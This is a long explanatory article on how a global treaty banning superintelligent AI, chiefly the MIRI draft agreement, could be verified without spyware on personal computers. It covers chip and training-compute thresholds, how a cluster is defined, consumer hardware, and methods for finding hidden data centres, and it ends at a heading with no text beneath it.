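# Verifying a global ban on advanced AI chips and research without surveillance software on personal computers

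## What would a global ban prohibit, and why does the question of spyware arise?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI system that would far outdo people at every kind of mental work. Several companies say they aim to build it, and a growing number of researchers, campaigners and legislators want governments to ban it. The more detailed proposals would also limit how much computation can go into creating a new AI system, put the chips that do this work under international control, and outlaw some AI research. Countries that distrust each other would accept such rules only if they could check each other's compliance. A common objection is that this would require spyware on every computer in the world. Whether that is true depends largely on how companies build AI systems today.

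### Chips, FLOP and training runs

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which determine how it responds to input. Training sets the parameters by running the model on many examples and adjusting their values slightly to improve the results. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian organisation that wants ASI development halted. The *Summary* of its draft treaty cites an estimate that by 2025 about thirty models had each taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) to train. The first was OpenAI's GPT-4.

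AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPUs, are processors built mainly for training and running AI models. In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares estimate that these chips do AI work tens to thousands of times faster than the general-purpose processor in a standard computer (*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*). An H100 performs up to 990 trillion operations a second. Writers on AI policy measure the speed of other chips, and of whole data centers, in H100-equivalents.

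A dozen of these chips would not be enough, because a single H100 running at full speed would need about 320 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten thousand of them, running at half their rated speed (a more realistic assumption), would need a little over three weeks. All ten thousand work on the same model and constantly exchange results, so developers pack them close together and connect them with very fast links. The largest data centres of mid-2025 held hundreds of thousands of AI chips, with an H100 priced at around $30,000. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that training one of the most powerful models takes months. Each chip draws roughly as much power as an average American home, so a large site needs as much electricity as a small city.

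### Why some people want a ban and others reject one

Yudkowsky and Soares, who both work at MIRI, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Whatever goals a model has come from a vast number of automatic adjustments during training, and nobody can yet set those goals by hand or read them from the model's parameters with confidence. If a system much more capable than people pursued something they had not intended, it might kill them to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect.

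One can support a ban with much less certainty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, rests its case on the weaker premise that even a 10% chance of extinction is far more than governments tolerate from nuclear power or any other industry. It cites a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences in which 38% put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 10% or more if someone builds AI that is better than humans at all tasks. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

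Many people in the field think the danger is smaller, and many who take it seriously prefer other remedies, such as licensing AI developers, strengthening defences against misuse, or pooling the work in one international project. Some would have the United States race ahead while slowing its rivals. Scher and colleagues consider these alternatives but reject them, mainly because nobody, including regulators, yet knows how to align a superintelligence with human values. They acknowledge that their own plan gives up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, imposes costs on industry and financial markets, and risks leaking secrets to inspectors. It also creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course does.

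The American government firmly opposes a global ban. In November 2026 President Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would not allow "anything to control or stifle SI", according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). "SI" is short for superintelligence, which his administration uses as a name for AI in general. An executive order rules out compulsory licensing of new models before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, and critics of tighter controls warn that a slowdown would make America less competitive. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has asked for a multilateral framework with independent oversight, which falls well short of a ban. The industry is split, and the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed,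 according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

Some legislators disagree with all of them. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in early September on bills in the United States and Britain. Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban ASI permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Sanders intends to reintroduce it in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. A national law would leave other countries free to continue development, so the bill also calls for international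 agreements, which Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes as one of its biggest challenges.

### The spyware question

The question of spyware arises because, if one superintelligence anywhere endangers everybody, a ban has to reach everybody. Computers are general-purpose machines, programs can be copied between them in seconds, and a forbidden program looks much like any other from the outside. Enforcing the ban therefore seems to require looking inside every computer. Yudkowsky and Soares begin their answer to this problem with "By acting soon" on another page of their supplement, *How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?*

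Training a modern AI takes a great many specialised chips close together, so stopping it means closing some enormous data centres and ending production of the most advanced AI chips. This would not affect consumer laptops, and proponents think most people would not notice the difference. Only a few manufacturers make suitable chips, and some of the key technology in their factories comes from a single company, ASML in the Netherlands, whose lithography machines print the finest circuit patterns. As of 2025, hidden chip factories were not a serious possibility, so governments could stop the supply at the known factories.

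Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a ban need not be very intrusive if it comes soon. They consider the job already harder in 2025 than it would have been in 2020 or even 2023, and companies are trying to open more factories. In their longer discussion of a shutdown, they say that finding and monitoring every relevant data centre looks quite possible so long as a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips to train. Better algorithms reduce that number. A finished model also needs far less hardware to run than to train, so if someone had already trained a dangerous model, copies could spread to places that no data-centre inspector would visit. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that other plans exist for a world that acts late, but these would restrict personal freedom more and be more likely to fail. Their position is therefore compatible with a late ban being very intrusive.

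Cutting off the supply also does nothing about the chips companies already own. The short answer leaves these chips out, but a treaty would have to address them.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues published an example treaty, the MIRI draft agreement, in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of as many states as possible. Members would ban training runs above a fixed number of FLOP (10²⁴ in the draft) and monitor some smaller runs. Any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing speed would count as a covered cluster and have to be kept in a declared facility, meaning a site that a state has reported to the treaty body and opened to monitoring. Inspectors would monitor AI chip production and track sales. Members would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and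 research that makes cheating harder to catch, such as methods for training one model across scattered sites. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would decide by consensus, and a technical body under it would coordinate verification and update the limits. Penalties would range from sanctions to, as a last resort, a cyber or military attack on a facility developing artificial superintelligence (ASI).

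Much AI use and development would stay legal, including existing chatbots and specialised systems for medicine or self-driving cars. The draft defines ASI as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors cannot wait for an AI to demonstrate that, so unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits counts as an attempt at ASI, whatever the developer intended. This rule will catch harmless projects, but inspectors can check compliance by counting chips and estimating FLOP.

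Scher and colleagues chose their limit on chips so that ordinary people would not break it. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it morally undesirable to try. They restrict research partly because, if algorithms kept improving, widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and they kept that sentence when the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. Washington and Beijing have since agreed to much less. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), they agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, and the American side expected to exchange advice on testing models before release. They then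 agreed that a human should take part in any military decision that uses AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither government has offered to let the other's inspectors into a data centre under these arrangements.

### What verification has to establish

Under such a treaty, each member would begin by declaring how many AI chips it has, where they are and what they are being used for. Some of this information could be false, as when a data centre supposedly running an old chatbot is in fact training a new model. The declaration could also be accurate but incomplete, as when a country lists ten data centres but has eleven.

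Inspectors can check for a false entry by visiting the declared site, counting the chips and checking what kind of work the chips are doing, which is known as chip-use verification. But nothing they do at ten declared sites will reveal an undeclared eleventh, so evidence of that site has to come from elsewhere. Factory records might show that 105,000 chips went to a country that has declared 100,000. A power station might be supplying a building with no obvious purpose, or an employee might disclose the site. States would also use their own satellites and signals interception, which arms-control treaties call national technical means. A strong enough suspicion could lead to a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to the suspected site. The search has no natural end, because an inspector who finds nothing has learned only about the places she looked at. Confidence about everywhere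 else grows slowly, as independent sources of evidence continue to show nothing suspicious.

Spyware would be a crude way to find undeclared activity, because it would inspect every computer. The MIRI draft agreement instead has states look for what a large undeclared project needs, chiefly chips, electricity and skilled people.

How well verification works depends on who is hiding. A government is best equipped to hide because it can put a data centre inside a mountain, instruct its officials to lie and keep its own police away. The useful evidence comes from sources it does not control: satellites, foreign suppliers' records, challenge inspections and defectors. Other countries would learn very little from software on its citizens' computers, since the cheating government would probably be the one collecting the reports. Scher and colleagues name secret state-backed projects and countries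 that never join as the two main threats to their agreement. A treaty gives no right to inspect non-members, so members would have to rely on export controls, intelligence work and outside pressure.

A company can afford thousands of chips but has to operate under some country's law. It buys from suppliers who keep invoices, pays an electricity bill, and employs people who may object to their work. If its government wants to comply with the ban, fairly ordinary regulation can do much to enforce it, including compulsory reporting, audits, protection for whistleblowers, and prison for executives. If the government is quietly protecting the company, other countries are dealing with a violation by a state and need the tools to respond to one.

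Individuals lack a state's secrecy and a company's budget. As long as a leading model requires 100,000 chips, one person at home could not plausibly build superintelligence. The individual who matters most under the draft is probably a skilled researcher with a new idea for making training cheaper, and interviews or a colleague's report seem more likely to reveal that idea than a scan of a laptop. Surveillance software on personal computers would still mainly target individuals, so the case for it depends on how much AI work an ordinary computer can do.

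## Where is the line between a personal computer and a controlled cluster?

A decent laptop can train a small AI model in an afternoon, and computer science students do this for homework. A ban on all AI training would therefore require enforcement on ordinary computers. The MIRI draft agreement avoids this by limiting both the total FLOP in a training run and the computing speed anyone may keep outside a declared facility. If unmonitored machines are slow enough, their owners would need years to complete a banned run, so nobody has to check what those machines are doing.

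### The limits on training

Under the draft, anyone may carry out a training run of up to 10²² FLOP without asking permission. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must report the run beforehand and hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve it in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are illegal, although the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.

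OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, took a few times 10²¹ FLOP to train, GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³, and GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵. So anyone could train a model on GPT-2's scale, but training one on GPT-3's scale would require permission, and training one on GPT-4's scale would be illegal. However, with today's methods, the amount of computation used to train GPT-2 produces a much better model than it did in 2019.

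Nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues set their limit below the level at which they expect current algorithms to be dangerous, with some margin in case algorithms improve. They describe many of the draft's numbers as best guesses and say many would need further study and revision. Some existing models already exceed their limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

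By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The developers of many of them have published the parameters, and no treaty can recall those copies. The draft lets people keep using these models but limits how far they can improve them. For models that predate the agreement, it bans any post-training run (additional training of a finished model) above 10²³ FLOP.

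### Why sixteen chips?

The limit on hardware follows from these limits on training. Nvidia rates an H100 at about 1,980 trillion operations a second when it works with 8-bit numbers, a coarse format that doubles its speed compared with the more usual 16 bits. (An 8-bit operation still counts as a full FLOP under the draft, so switching to the coarser format is no way around the rules.) Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and Scher and colleagues assume that a well-run project gets half the rated speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s would then perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Dividing each limit by that speed gives the time it takes to reach it:

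| Size of run | 16 H100s | 8 H100s | 1 H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (approval needed above this) | 7.3 days | 15 days | 117 days |
| 10²³ FLOP (limit for post-training older models) | 73 days | 146 days | 3.2 years |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (limit for all training) | 2 years | 4 years | 32 years |

An owner of sixteen undeclared H100s could therefore exceed the approval threshold in about a week. Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained with around 10²² FLOP have so far looked harmless. They care more that reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take two years, which they consider "somewhat impractical". That seems fair, though not very reassuring, since a patient owner could still do it. The resulting model would be on a scale that the leading companies passed years ago, and a colleague might report the project during those two years.

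The limit on post-training is much less protected. Sixteen H100s reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, so somebody could download a strong model and give it an illegal amount of extra training without owning enough chips to attract an inspector. How much this matters depends on how far post-training on that scale can improve a model, and if it can improve one a lot, sixteen chips are too many to allow without inspection.

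### What counts as one cluster?

A limit on cluster size gives people a reason to split up their chips. Someone with thirty H100s could put fifteen in each of two buildings and claim to have two small clusters.

Under the draft, chips count together if they are in the same place, if the connections between the machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second (Gbit/s) in total, or if they are networked to work on a job together. Governments also promise not to break up clusters or move chips between sites to stay under the limit.

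The 25 Gbit/s threshold is a rough test of whether chips in different places could train a model together using ordinary methods. During training, the machines repeatedly exchange their adjustments to the model's parameters. For a model with eight billion parameters, at 16 bits each, a full set of adjustments is 128 gigabits. Sending it takes about five seconds at 25 Gbit/s and more than two minutes over a 1 Gbit/s home connection, and a training run may need many thousands of such exchanges. Scher and colleagues chose a figure faster than internet connections outside data centres so that home users would not exceed it by accident. A few fibre companies now sell households lines of 25 Gbit/s or more, but such a line matters only if the chips it connects total more than 16 H100-equivalents.

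Chips that work together over slower connections still legally count as one cluster. They are much harder to recognise because their traffic could pass for ordinary internet use. Researchers are developing methods to train models this way, and the draft would restrict that research.

A later revision of the draft adds a limit on memory, also intended to prevent illicit distributed training. An AI chip holds the model it is working on in its own fast memory, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of this memory. A set of chips with more than 1,280 GB, the equivalent of sixteen H100s, is a covered cluster even if its speed is below the limit.

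### Gaming cards, consoles and laptops

Very few people own an H100, but hundreds of millions own a device with a graphics processor. AI chips were developed from graphics processors, and the best gaming cards are still good at AI work. The RTX 5090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card when it came out in January 2025, has between a fifth and two-fifths of an H100's rated speed at 16 bits. The lower figure applies when results are added up at higher precision, as developers normally do in training. Under the draft's formula, the higher figure seems to apply.

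Consoles and laptops are far slower. Sony rates the PlayStation 5 at 10.3 trillion operations a second with 32-bit numbers, and it manages about twice that with 16-bit numbers, or a fiftieth of an H100. Microsoft requires laptops sold under its "Copilot+" label to have an AI processor capable of at least 40 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which is also about a fiftieth. The manufacturers' ratings give these numbers for crossing the draft's line:

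| Device | Speed (H100 = 1) | Number that exceeds the speed limit | Number that exceeds the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, 80 GB | 1 | 17 | 17 |
| Nvidia B200, a newer AI chip, 180 GB | 2.3 | 8 | 8 |
| RTX 5090 gaming card, 32 GB | 0.2–0.4 | 38–76 | 41 |
| PlayStation 5, 16 GB | 0.02 | about 770 | 81 |
| Copilot+ laptop, 16 GB | 0.02 | about 790 | 81 |

These ratings overstate the capability of small machines. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a 2026 essay, points out that communication delays and limited memory make a small chip far less useful in a group than its raw speed suggests.

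Gaming cards are much closer to AI chips in computing power than Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement suggests. Its figure of tens to thousands of times compares AI chips with a standard computer's general-purpose processor. Some readers objected online that this was the wrong comparison, because owners of powerful graphics cards would reach the limit first and even a laptop has most of its computing power in its graphics processor. One objector also claimed that an H100 and an RTX 5080, a step below the 5090, both perform about 50 trillion operations a second and differ mainly in memory. That is roughly right for 32-bit arithmetic, but the H100 is much faster at the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses and has faster memory, as the objector later conceded.

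A contributor to the supplement agreed that the prohibition would begin to apply at graphics cards, but defended the comparison with ordinary computers because it shows how much the treaty would burden the public. Banning the very best gaming cards would be tolerable, but banning laptops would be hugely expensive or impossible. The contributor knew of no good study, but guessed that an H100 is between 3 and 300 times better at AI work than most consumer laptops, and probably less than ten times better than the best gaming cards. Nvidia also sells desktop cards specifically for AI, often with at least a third of a data-centre chip's performance, and the contributor expected the treaty to control those. The technical body would decide exactly what counts as an AI chip.

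An RTX 5090 is rated within a factor of five of an H100, so the readers were right that "thousands of times" doesn't apply to gaming cards. But ordinary laptops and consoles are so slow that no household could reach the speed limit with them.

The memory limit could cover ordinary computers. Consoles and many laptops have a single pool of memory that the graphics processor shares with everything else. If the technical body counts this as an AI chip's memory, 81 laptops with 16 GB each would exceed the limit. Because chips in the same place count together, an ordinary office with that many laptops would be a covered cluster. Some hobbyists' home setups would be covered too. In 2025 Apple sold a desktop computer, the Mac Studio, with up to 512 GB of shared memory for a little under $10,000, and enthusiasts connect several of them to run large AI models at home. Three of the 512 GB machines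 have 1,536 GB in total, which is over the limit.

Scher and colleagues say that nobody should break the rules by accident because of a few old games consoles. But they also say that there is no sharp boundary between AI chips and other advanced chips, which is why they measure the total capacity of a cluster. They leave the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex that nobody has written. The annex could exempt shared memory, or ignore any device below a certain speed. The second option would be simple and would protect nearly everyone, but if the cut-off were high enough to exempt gaming cards, a company could legally fill a warehouse with them.

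That is plausible, since cryptocurrency miners filled warehouses with gaming cards until 2022, when Ethereum stopped relying on them. Forty-one RTX 5090s would have cost about $82,000 at the launch price of $2,000 each (shops have often charged much more), plus the computers to put them in. That is much less than the price of sixteen H100s. The cards would be an awkward way to train a large model. At full power they would draw more than 20 kilowatts, far more than the wiring in a spare bedroom can supply, but a small business with an industrial unit could run them.

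Work on tracking chips has largely left out gaming cards. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, covers only specialised AI chips and leaves for further research whether consumer hardware could also be used to violate an agreement. Epoch AI, which estimates how many AI chips exist, does not count gaming cards either. A treaty body that relied on such counts could know where nearly all the H100s were but have little idea who owned large collections of gaming cards.

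### Who would be over the line?

Most individuals could not afford sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025 according to Scher and colleagues. The essay on chip regulation gives a 2026 price of $40,000 per H100, which would make sixteen cost $640,000, but that is a commentator's round figure, so the difference may not mean that prices have risen. The essay defends the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan for the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040, which would regulate AI chips through the factories that make them, the companies that buy them and the data centres that house them. It tells readers that a device costing less than $40,000 does not contain an H100. Phones and laptops pass this test, but under the MIRI draft a room full of gaming cards can be a covered cluster without any H100s.

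The training limits are unlikely to affect a hobbyist with one or two gaming cards. On the same assumptions as before, a single RTX 5090 running continuously would need between nine and eighteen months to reach 10²² FLOP, and at least 75 years to reach 10²⁴. Adapting a downloaded model to a new task usually takes far less computation than either. The hobbyists they might affect are the few with dozens of cards, and perhaps the owners of those Mac Studios.

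The limit would affect universities and small firms much more. A laboratory could keep two of Nvidia's standard eight-chip H100 servers in a building and be exactly at the limit, but a third would make all of them a covered cluster. A single server with eight of the newer B200 chips is about as fast as eighteen H100s, so it would exceed the limit by itself. The definition also doesn't distinguish between owners, so two research groups on different floors, each with a couple of H100 servers, would presumably have to count them together.

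The owner of a cluster above the line keeps the chips but has to declare them, give at least fourteen days' notice before moving them, and accept monitoring. A large data centre can stay where it is and remain privately owned. Small clusters may have to move into a bigger facility, where their owners would use them remotely. Scher and colleagues think this is a reasonable demand because so many people already rent computers in the cloud. They are probably right about a start-up that rents everything, but a hospital that keeps its own server so that patient records never leave the building would have better grounds for complaint.

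The approval threshold may burden academics more than the limit on chips. By a common rule of thumb, 10²² FLOP is enough to train a model with one billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion word fragments. That is a small model by commercial standards, but university researchers train models this size and somewhat larger. Above the threshold, they would need inspectors from two governments on the premises before starting. The technical body could presume approval for some kinds of work, which would help if it acted quickly.

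### Eight chips, or fewer?

On the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a stricter rule that individuals should own no more than "(say) eight" unmonitored H100s. They admit that something would be lost, but point out that nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, so the rule would affect few people. They also see no sense in trying to find out exactly how large a data centre can be before it becomes dangerous, because in their view everyone dies if the limit is too high, while a limit that is too low hampers some interesting projects.

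The book's rule sets a different number from the MIRI draft, and it would limit what a person owns, while the draft limits what is in one place or on one network. Someone with nine H100s in nine different towns would break the book's rule but could comply with the draft. Ten friends with eight each would comply with the book's rule, at least as stated, until they connected their chips. Under the draft, they would then have a covered cluster of eighty. A real treaty should probably include both kinds of limit.

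Halving the number of chips doubles the time needed for a banned run, from two years to four. Scher and colleagues say their own limit may have to come down to eight chips. Under their draft, the head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately in an emergency, for thirty days, before needing the executive council's agreement. Better algorithms would be an obvious reason to lower it.

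A low threshold is harder to enforce, which the argument for erring on the low side leaves out. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect it to become quite difficult. They say that even their threshold of 16 is a challenge, and they chose it partly because anything lower looked increasingly infeasible. A 16-chip cluster fits in a single equipment rack and uses no more electricity than many small businesses. The draft asks governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, but it does not require a register of every chip, and somebody who bought gaming cards a few at a time would stay below the level at which sales are monitored.

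A lower limit would also affect people who own powerful home computers. Nineteen RTX 5090s would exceed a limit of eight H100-equivalents, as would two of the largest Mac Studios if memory counted. A single home computer with three RTX 5090s would exceed a limit of one H100-equivalent, as would a laptop with 128 GB of memory, which Apple already sells, if memory counted. At that limit, inspectors would have to look for violations in people's homes.

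## How would existing chips be found, and how many could stay hidden?

By the time a treaty took effect, millions of AI chips would already be in use. The MIRI draft agreement would first require anyone with a covered cluster to report it to their own government. Each government would have 120 days from the start of the treaty to send the technical body a register of all covered clusters in its territory. The register would give each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, how they are connected, and any serial numbers they have. Governments would have to send an updated version at least every 90 days.

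Serial numbers make the register much harder to fake. Without them, a government could declare 5,000 chips in each of two buildings and show inspectors the same 5,000 twice. Inspectors can also compare the numbers with the manufacturer's records. Broken chips stay on the register until the technical body certifies their destruction, because a government could otherwise write off working chips as scrap.

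Finding unreported clusters is harder, and Scher and colleagues divide the task in two. Each country's own authorities look for clusters that companies, universities or individuals have hidden. Other countries must then check that those authorities searched properly and are not hiding anything themselves. Police can demand invoices and search buildings, but a foreign government has only the access that the treaty gives its inspectors, so a method that works well for police may not help a foreign government much.

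### How many chips are there, and who has them?

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing speed of more than 15 million H100s. The estimate covers only the five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and includes no sales before 2022. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the stock tripled during 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that trend continued through 2026, the total would be around 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

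The chips are fairly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The two countries that would lead the MIRI coalition therefore have more than four-fifths of it. Most of the chips are in a small number of very large sites. The largest had about 300,000 H100-equivalents by June 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest site doubles every seven months. Inspectors who began with the biggest sites could account for most of the world's chips quickly, though most clusters are small and would take much longer to find.

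Sales records are the obvious place to look for the remaining chips. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of records from chip designers and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Domestic authorities would see the complete records, and foreign inspectors would check samples. Even a classified government project has probably bought its chips from an ordinary supplier at some point. Data centres also need other specialised components, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests asking the suppliers of those components for their records too.

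Outsiders can already estimate how many AI chips exist and who owns most of them without seeing any invoices. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's shipments from its quarterly revenue and the price of each chip, then compares the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped four million chips of the H100's generation and three million of the next by October 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* uses Epoch's figures to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. About 1.1 million of the others are in China, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Investigators could probably trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. The paper treats this number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

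Even if investigators accounted for 99% of the 20.2 million chips, about 200,000 would be missing. That many H100s in one place could reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under an hour and a half. The missing number will grow with the stock unless the records improve. Records are particularly poor in China, partly because smugglers had probably already brought in between 100,000 and a million H100s when Scher and colleagues wrote. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* offers only the hope that the American government keeps a credible secret estimate.

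A chip's location may also be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI had found the buildings that house only about 15% of the 20.2 million. Its researchers were looking only for the largest sites and relied on public sources. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes them going through satellite images, building permits and other local legal documents. Domestic authorities could ask each owner for an address. A foreign government would have more trouble, particularly in a country that doesn't publish building permits.

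### How large does a site have to be before it stands out?

A site missing from the paperwork still needs electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and servers and network equipment roughly double this. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives about 70 megawatts (MW) for 100,000 H100s alone and about 150 MW with the other equipment, or 1.5 kilowatts (kW) per chip. Cooling has historically taken 25–40% of the electricity in air-cooled data centres. At 25%, the total is 2 kW per chip, although an efficient modern site would need less.

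| H100s | Chips alone | With servers and network | With cooling too | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 kW | 150 kW | 200 kW | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 0.7 MW | 1.5 MW | 2 MW | 11.7 days |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 15 MW | 20 MW | 1.2 days |
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 150 MW | 200 MW | 0.1 day |

As before, the times are based on chips running at half their rated speed. The sites that can break the limit fastest therefore also use the most power.

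Sites of 10,000 chips or more usually have their own electrical substations and give off a lot of heat, both of which show up in satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU*, which assumes a lower power draw of about 1 kW per chip, focuses mainly on the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s could fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it would need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building would look unusual.

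A site with 1,000 chips looks mostly ordinary from the outside, because it can use air-cooled chillers, which are also common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with a few ordinary air-conditioning units, of a kind that 43% of American commercial buildings have. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but they still photograph only the outside of the building, and a government can keep them out of its airspace.

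In a small experiment, Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site in his sample that drew more than 10 MW but missed all four of the smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to establish the power draw below which detection fails, and *How to Catch a GPU* notes that its figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may well do better than Clymer's program.

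The figure of 10,000 will rise as chips become more efficient. Nvidia's B200 draws about 1,000 watts and does the work of 2.3 H100s, so it needs nearly 40% less power for the same computing speed. A site using B200s could have about 16,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000 while staying just under 10 MW.

Electricity records have much the same problem. A data centre uses about as much power at night as during the day, while most commercial buildings use far less. A utility will certainly notice a customer drawing 10 MW, but it has others like it. One estimate cited in *How to Catch a GPU* puts between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and this is probably an undercount. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run day and night, and the American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some drawing up to 500 MW. Inspectors could visit all of these sites.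 Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has converted it into a data centre.

Searching electricity records becomes impractical for small sites, because a steady demand of 100 kW is typical of mid-sized businesses with refrigeration or telephone equipment, and the United States alone has millions of these. Foreign verifiers would also need the utility's cooperation to get the records, and a state that owns the utility could alter them. A site could avoid the utility by generating its own power. Some American data centres already plan to do this for ordinary commercial reasons, so it may soon stop looking suspicious.

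### How would anyone find a hundred chips?

Finding fewer than about a thousand chips depends on what people know and are willing to tell the authorities, including those who sold the servers, installed the cooling or repair the machines. Scher and colleagues would interview researchers, data-centre operators, air-conditioning technicians and hardware sellers. Domestic authorities could conduct these interviews on a large scale. Foreign inspectors would use them mainly as spot checks, and might have reason to suspect that witnesses had been told what to say.

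Governments could also buy chips from their owners, or reward owners who keep their chips but move them into a monitored building, perhaps with subsidised electricity. They would buy broken chips too, at a lower price, to keep people from repairing them later and using them in secret. Scher and colleagues think such programmes could do a large part of the work of gathering chips within a country. The programmes would suit a university with two old servers it barely needs. They wouldn't persuade someone who wants the chips for a banned training run, though they might make it harder for that person to buy more.

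Police could pose as buyers or sellers of unreported chips, though they could hardly do so in another country without its consent. Insiders could also provide tips, and the draft offers whistleblowers protection and asylum.

Scher and colleagues rate each method's usefulness at several cluster sizes. The table shows the smallest size, in H100-equivalents, at which they rate the method very useful.

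| Method | What it reveals | For domestic authorities | For foreign verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | What owners declare | 16 | 16 |
| Sales records | Who bought the chips | 1,000 (some use down to 16) | 16 |
| Satellite and thermal images | Cooling equipment, substations, heat | 10,000 (some use at 1,000) | 10,000 (some use at 1,000) |
| Electricity data | Large, steady demand | None (some use from 10,000 up) | 10,000 |
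| Interviews | What builders, sellers and technicians know | 100 (some use at 16) | None (some use at every size) |
| Payment for chips | Chips that owners will give up | 16 (no use above 1,000) | None (some use at every size) |
| Tips from insiders | What insiders disclose | None (some use at every size) | 16 |

These ratings are judgements, and a few are surprising. For clusters of 16 chips, sales records are rated better for foreign verifiers than for the police, even though the police would have complete records and foreign verifiers would have only samples. This may be because foreign verifiers care about the national total and don't need to find every small cluster. Mandatory reporting also rates highly for foreign verifiers at every cluster size. It gives them a declaration to test, but a government hiding a cluster will leave it out.

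Tips are the only method here that foreign verifiers can use to find a small cluster without going through the government they suspect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that whistleblower programmes would remain effective if a developer split its work among small clusters. That seems right for a project spread over fifty sites, because it would need many staff. It seems less likely for a single rack of chips, which might need only two people. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

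### Does the timetable work?

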